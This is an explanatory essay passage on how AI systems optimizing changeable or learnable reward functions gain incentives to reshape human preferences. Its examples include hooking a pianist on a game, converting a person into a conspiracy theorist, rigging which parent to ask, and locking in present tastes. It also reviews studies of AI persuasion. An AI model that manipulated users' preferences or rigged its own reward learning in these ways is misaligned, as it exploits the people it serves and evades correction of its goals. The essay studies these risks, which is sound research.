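Suppose an AI plans ten evenings for a man who likes playing the piano. An evening of practice is worth 1 to him, so ten are worth 10. The AI could instead spend the first evening getting him hooked on an online game. That evening would be worth 0, but by his new tastes each of the next nine would be worth 3, for a total of 27. By his original tastes, all ten evenings would be worth 0.

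| Plan | Total by his original tastes | Total by the tastes he has each evening |
|---|---|---|
| Piano every evening | 10 | 10 |
| Hook him, then nine evenings of the game | 0 | 27 |

If the designers fix the target at his original tastes, the AI keeps him at the piano, because 10 is more than 0. If the target follows his actual learning, the AI gets him hooked, because 27 is more than 10. The AI in Yudkowsky's example did the same kind of thing when it altered its programmer to want what was plentiful.

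With an extrapolated target, the answer depends on what he would prefer after reflection. Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability p that reflection would lead him to value the game and see no point in the piano. The game then scores 27p and the piano 10(1 − p), so the AI gets him hooked whenever p is above 10/37, or about 27%. It might do this even if it thinks he would probably disapprove. He might also decide on reflection that he likes the game but objects to how he came to like it, which would count against hooking him. The AI has to extrapolate from the man as he was before it intervened, because otherwise it could influence what he would conclude on reflection by hooking him.

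These comparisons assume that his old and new tastes can be measured on the same scale. If a unit of enjoyment after the change is worth less than about 0.37 of a unit before it, the 27 becomes less than 10, and the piano scores higher even when the target follows his learning. Someone has to choose that conversion rate, and the man might choose a different one after the change than before it.

### When a person's tastes are part of the state

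Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a general form. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI's action in one state sets the chances of the next state and earns a reward. They then make the person's reward function part of what the AI can alter. In their model, θ covers whatever in her mind affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and moods. The model specifies

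P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the chance that action a, taken in situation s when her condition is θ, leads to situation s′ and condition θ′. A person in condition θ rates that step at R_θ(s, a, s′).

The same person can rate a step differently in different conditions, so the model alone does not determine what the AI should maximise. Treating θ like any other part of the situation, and using one reward function that takes it into account, still involves choosing which tastes to use. Carroll and colleagues argue that, on the most straightforward reading, such a function rates each step by the tastes the person has at that step, which is the choice that leads the AI to get the pianist hooked.

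The ratings alone don't determine the right choice either. In one of their examples, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Once the AI has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates the theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, an AI that follows the tastes he has at each step would get 30 by leaving him alone and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by converting him. In another example, Diana is on the sofa scrolling through her phone and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her. Once it has nudged her into exercising, she feels energetic and wants it to continue. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, so anyone who thinks the AI should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana needs a rule that uses more than the ratings. Similarly, many people would approve of the ten-evening plan if the AI were replacing the game with the piano.

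Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose ratings count.

| Notion | What the AI aims for | Closest view of values | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total when her tastes at each step rate that step | Values follow her actual learning | It rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The highest total by her tastes at the end | Values lie wherever her actual learning leads | It ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
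| Initial reward | The highest total by her tastes at the start | Values lie in her present decision policy | It can lock in those tastes, or change her in order to satisfy them |
| Natural shifts reward | The highest total by the tastes she would have had at each step without the AI | Values follow her learning, without the AI's influence | It gives no credit for better tastes the AI could help her reach, and can still change her |
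| Constrained real-time reward | The same as real-time reward, but without altering how her tastes would have developed | Values follow her learning, and the AI must not affect it | It often allows the AI to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The best next step by her tastes now | Values lie in a single time-slice | The AI can still change her in one step, and it plans badly |
| Privileged reward | The highest total by one chosen reward function | Values are latent, or lie at the end of reflection, as in CEV | Someone has to choose the function, and serving it can move her away from it |
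| ParetoUD | A plan that no version of her thinks worse than the AI's absence | Reflection has several end points, and the AI acts where they agree | It often allows the AI to do nothing |

Some existing systems resemble these notions, at least under simplifying assumptions. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time comes close to real-time reward, because users click according to their tastes at the time. Developers often train language models by having people compare finished answers, which is similar to final reward. A model can do well in those comparisons by flattering people or hiding information from them.

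An AI that optimizes initial reward can keep a person in a life they hate, even though it gains nothing by giving them new tastes for their own sake. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. His AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and rate every step of it at −10. Under initial reward, the AI serves his starting tastes, so it makes him a poet and keeps him one. Natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because without the AI he would have gone on wanting to write.

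Their own proposal, ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability), allows a plan only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among the allowed plans, it picks one that cannot be improved for one reward function without a loss for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. But the rule gives less protection to people whose lives would go worse without the AI's help. If the pianist would have practised on five of the ten evenings without help, hooking him scores 0 instead of 5 by his original tastes, so the rule forbids it. If he would have stared at the wall every evening, hooking him is no worse by his original tastes and far better by his new ones, so the rule allows it.

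### How far ahead the AI plans

An AI that planned only one evening at a time would never hook the pianist, since the first evening on the game is worth 0. If it planned two evenings at a time, it would hook him, because the game would be worth 3 in total and the piano only 2. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a model with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI that follows actual tastes has a reason to make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

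The man's objection may only postpone this. Suppose he hates being hooked so much that he rates the first evening at −20. Over ten evenings, hooking him then scores −20 + 27 = 7, which is less than the piano scores. Over twelve, it scores −20 + 33 = 13, which beats the piano's 12, because the AI counts his objection once but adds his new enjoyment each later evening. A higher-order preference would protect him better as a veto than as a score the AI can outweigh, but Carroll and colleagues note that their model doesn't explicitly represent preferences about changes in taste.

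Making an AI plan less far ahead is not a general solution. Clickbait can win a reader's attention but later make her distrust the site. An AI that plans only one step ahead shows her the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may anticipate that distrust. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Learning a target without steering it

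Real AI systems would have to learn what a person values while acting on what they have learned so far. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines when an AI can steer this learning process. It defines a learning process as a rule that takes the AI's whole history of actions and observations, h, and gives a probability for each possible reward function, R.

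The process is unriggable if the AI's choice of plan makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. It is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on what the world is like, and the history is merely evidence about that. With μ for a possible world,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

In one example, a child or a robot must find out whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to do well.

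| What the robot believes about its parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will say "banker" and he will say "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

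In the riggable case, the robot asks its mother because her answer gives it the easier goal. It would ask her even if doing so lowered its score by 1 whichever career is right, since 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also simulated a robot that knew both parents would say "doctor", and it avoided asking. Without an answer, the process treated the two careers as equally likely, so the robot went for the banker's money and expected a score of 4.9. It scored −0.1 by the doctor's reward function, when it could have scored 0.9.

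When the parents' answers are independent, the robot cannot make either career more likely, but it can still determine which career it gets by choosing which parent to ask. In a similar chess example, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white with the goal that white wins, or plays black with the goal that black wins. Before the toss, the program can press a button that reverses its goal without changing which side it plays. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the program presses the button because its goal will then be for its own side to lose, which is easy to achieve.

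This kind of unriggability is also fragile. As *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains, if the robot finds its mother's diary and learns what she is likely to say, it can rig the result by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents have already agreed on an answer, the diary tells the robot what either of them would say, so it gains nothing by choosing between them.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An AI told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now can write that reward itself. If it must instead maximise the reward someone would have written had nobody turned it on, writing in the envelope would not help it. For the pianist, this means serving the tastes he would have had without the AI, as natural shifts reward does. The designers would have to define in advance what his life without the AI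 would have been like, which gets harder the longer he has lived with it. They would also have to get the definition right before turning the AI on, because a process that people can modify while the AI is running is almost certainly riggable.

### Whether a latent value is out of reach

*Uninfluenceable agents* describes the ideal as learning that depends only on an outside fact the agent cannot control. A latent value may seem to be such a fact. If the pianist tries the game and asks for more, his request is evidence that he values it. But if the AI used tricks that would make anybody ask for more, it should discount the request, as the man who ate the escamoles discounted his disgust. An AI that reasons this way cannot make its target easier to satisfy by getting him hooked on the game.

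This works only if the AI cannot alter the latent value. If months of gaming, or a drug, would make the man truly value the game, the AI could create the fact it is supposed to learn. De Font-Reaulx avoids the problem by holding that basic value never changes. Wentworth and Lorell think that values sometimes change, so they cannot avoid it this way. They could tell the AI to serve the latent value the man had on the day he switched it on, since it cannot alter the past. That would make the process uninfluenceable, but the AI would keep serving that value even if the man's values later changed.

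### Locking in present values

An AI whose target is frozen at a person's original tastes can have a reason to prevent new ones. Suppose that after five evenings the pianist would happily give up music for painting. By his original tastes, the ten evenings would then be worth only 5. If the AI spent the fifth evening putting him off the painting class, it would lose that evening's value but keep him at the piano for the remaining five, for a total of 9.

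Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his tastes, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers by chance, it tries to convert him back. Asking him again every year might not help, because he would ask for more of the same each time. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its goals from a man who endorses his unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot encourages those habits, even though he might otherwise have come to question them.

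The same thing could happen to a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants try to satisfy the preferences they currently infer for a user, without allowing for changes in the user or society. If millions of assistants in 1960 had chosen reading to suit each user's views about working wives, they could have slowed a change that most people now welcome.

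Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that designers should regulate AI's influence on people's preferences because they cannot prevent it. They want changes that people endorse on reflection and that do not result from manipulation. This approach neither locks in people's current preferences nor lets an AI change them freely, but it requires a standard for which changes are legitimate. In a later version of the paper (2026), they accept that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

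### How far AI changes people now

How much these incentives matter depends partly on what AI can change. A woman who learns that a tax hurts poor families may turn against it because she values fairness as much as ever, so only her opinion has changed. Kanwal and Tran distinguish values from short-term wants, practical goals and identity, and describe values as the most abstract and persistent of the four. A change in values should therefore last and show up in many kinds of decisions.

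Conversations with AI can change opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Models persuaded best when instructed to provide facts and evidence, while tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point. This suggests that the models mostly changed what people believed about the issues. Some of those beliefs were false, because the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

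The effect is much smaller when an assistant has to wait for the subject to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 American voters use a purpose-built assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it an opening. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07). One openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, measured immediately afterwards. The quiet assistant had no opening with 40% of its group. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, their views still moved by only about 0.06.

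AI can also change what people do without changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a short conversation with an AI raised the share of British adults who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI that inferred people's values from their behaviour could persuade them to act and then mistake those actions for evidence of what they value.

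Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average of the high ratings had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. Among the 26 who had given low ratings, the average of those ratings had risen from 3.2 to 4.7. Ratings did not change for acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot.

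Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them. The acts in the neutral condition started near the middle, so they are an imperfect comparison. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. But the chatbot had no consistent effect on how much punishment people wanted, and someone may judge the manager less harshly because she has thought of an excuse for him. The study is therefore good evidence of lasting changes in judgements about particular acts, but weaker evidence of changes in the values behind them.

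Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured general values directly. They had 200 American adults advise people facing three real dilemmas and fill in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's scheme after each. For the second dilemma, 150 talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. Those who talked with an AI gave more weight to personal interests and less to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost vanished after the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. Talking took a few minutes longer than reading, which may explain part of the effect.

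Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting order of values from the priorities active while she makes a decision, and their result concerns only the active priorities. The conversation seems to have been part of the situation in which people answered, like Masha's hunger. Still, someone who accepted a job abroad during those few minutes would have to live with the choice for years.

None of these experiments shows a lasting change in someone's general values, but none followed people for more than a few months. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations every eight weeks would probably be too small for Velez and colleagues to detect. If such shifts accumulated for ten years, they would total 1.3 standard deviations, though the weekly surveys in that study showed no clear sign of accumulation.

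Trying to change someone's tastes can also be worthwhile for an AI that will probably fail. Suppose hooking the pianist works with probability q, and if it fails he goes back to the piano the next evening. An AI whose target follows his actual tastes can expect 27q + 9(1 − q), or 9 + 18q, which is more than 10 whenever q is above 1/18, or about 6%. Over a hundred evenings, a chance of about half a percent would be enough.
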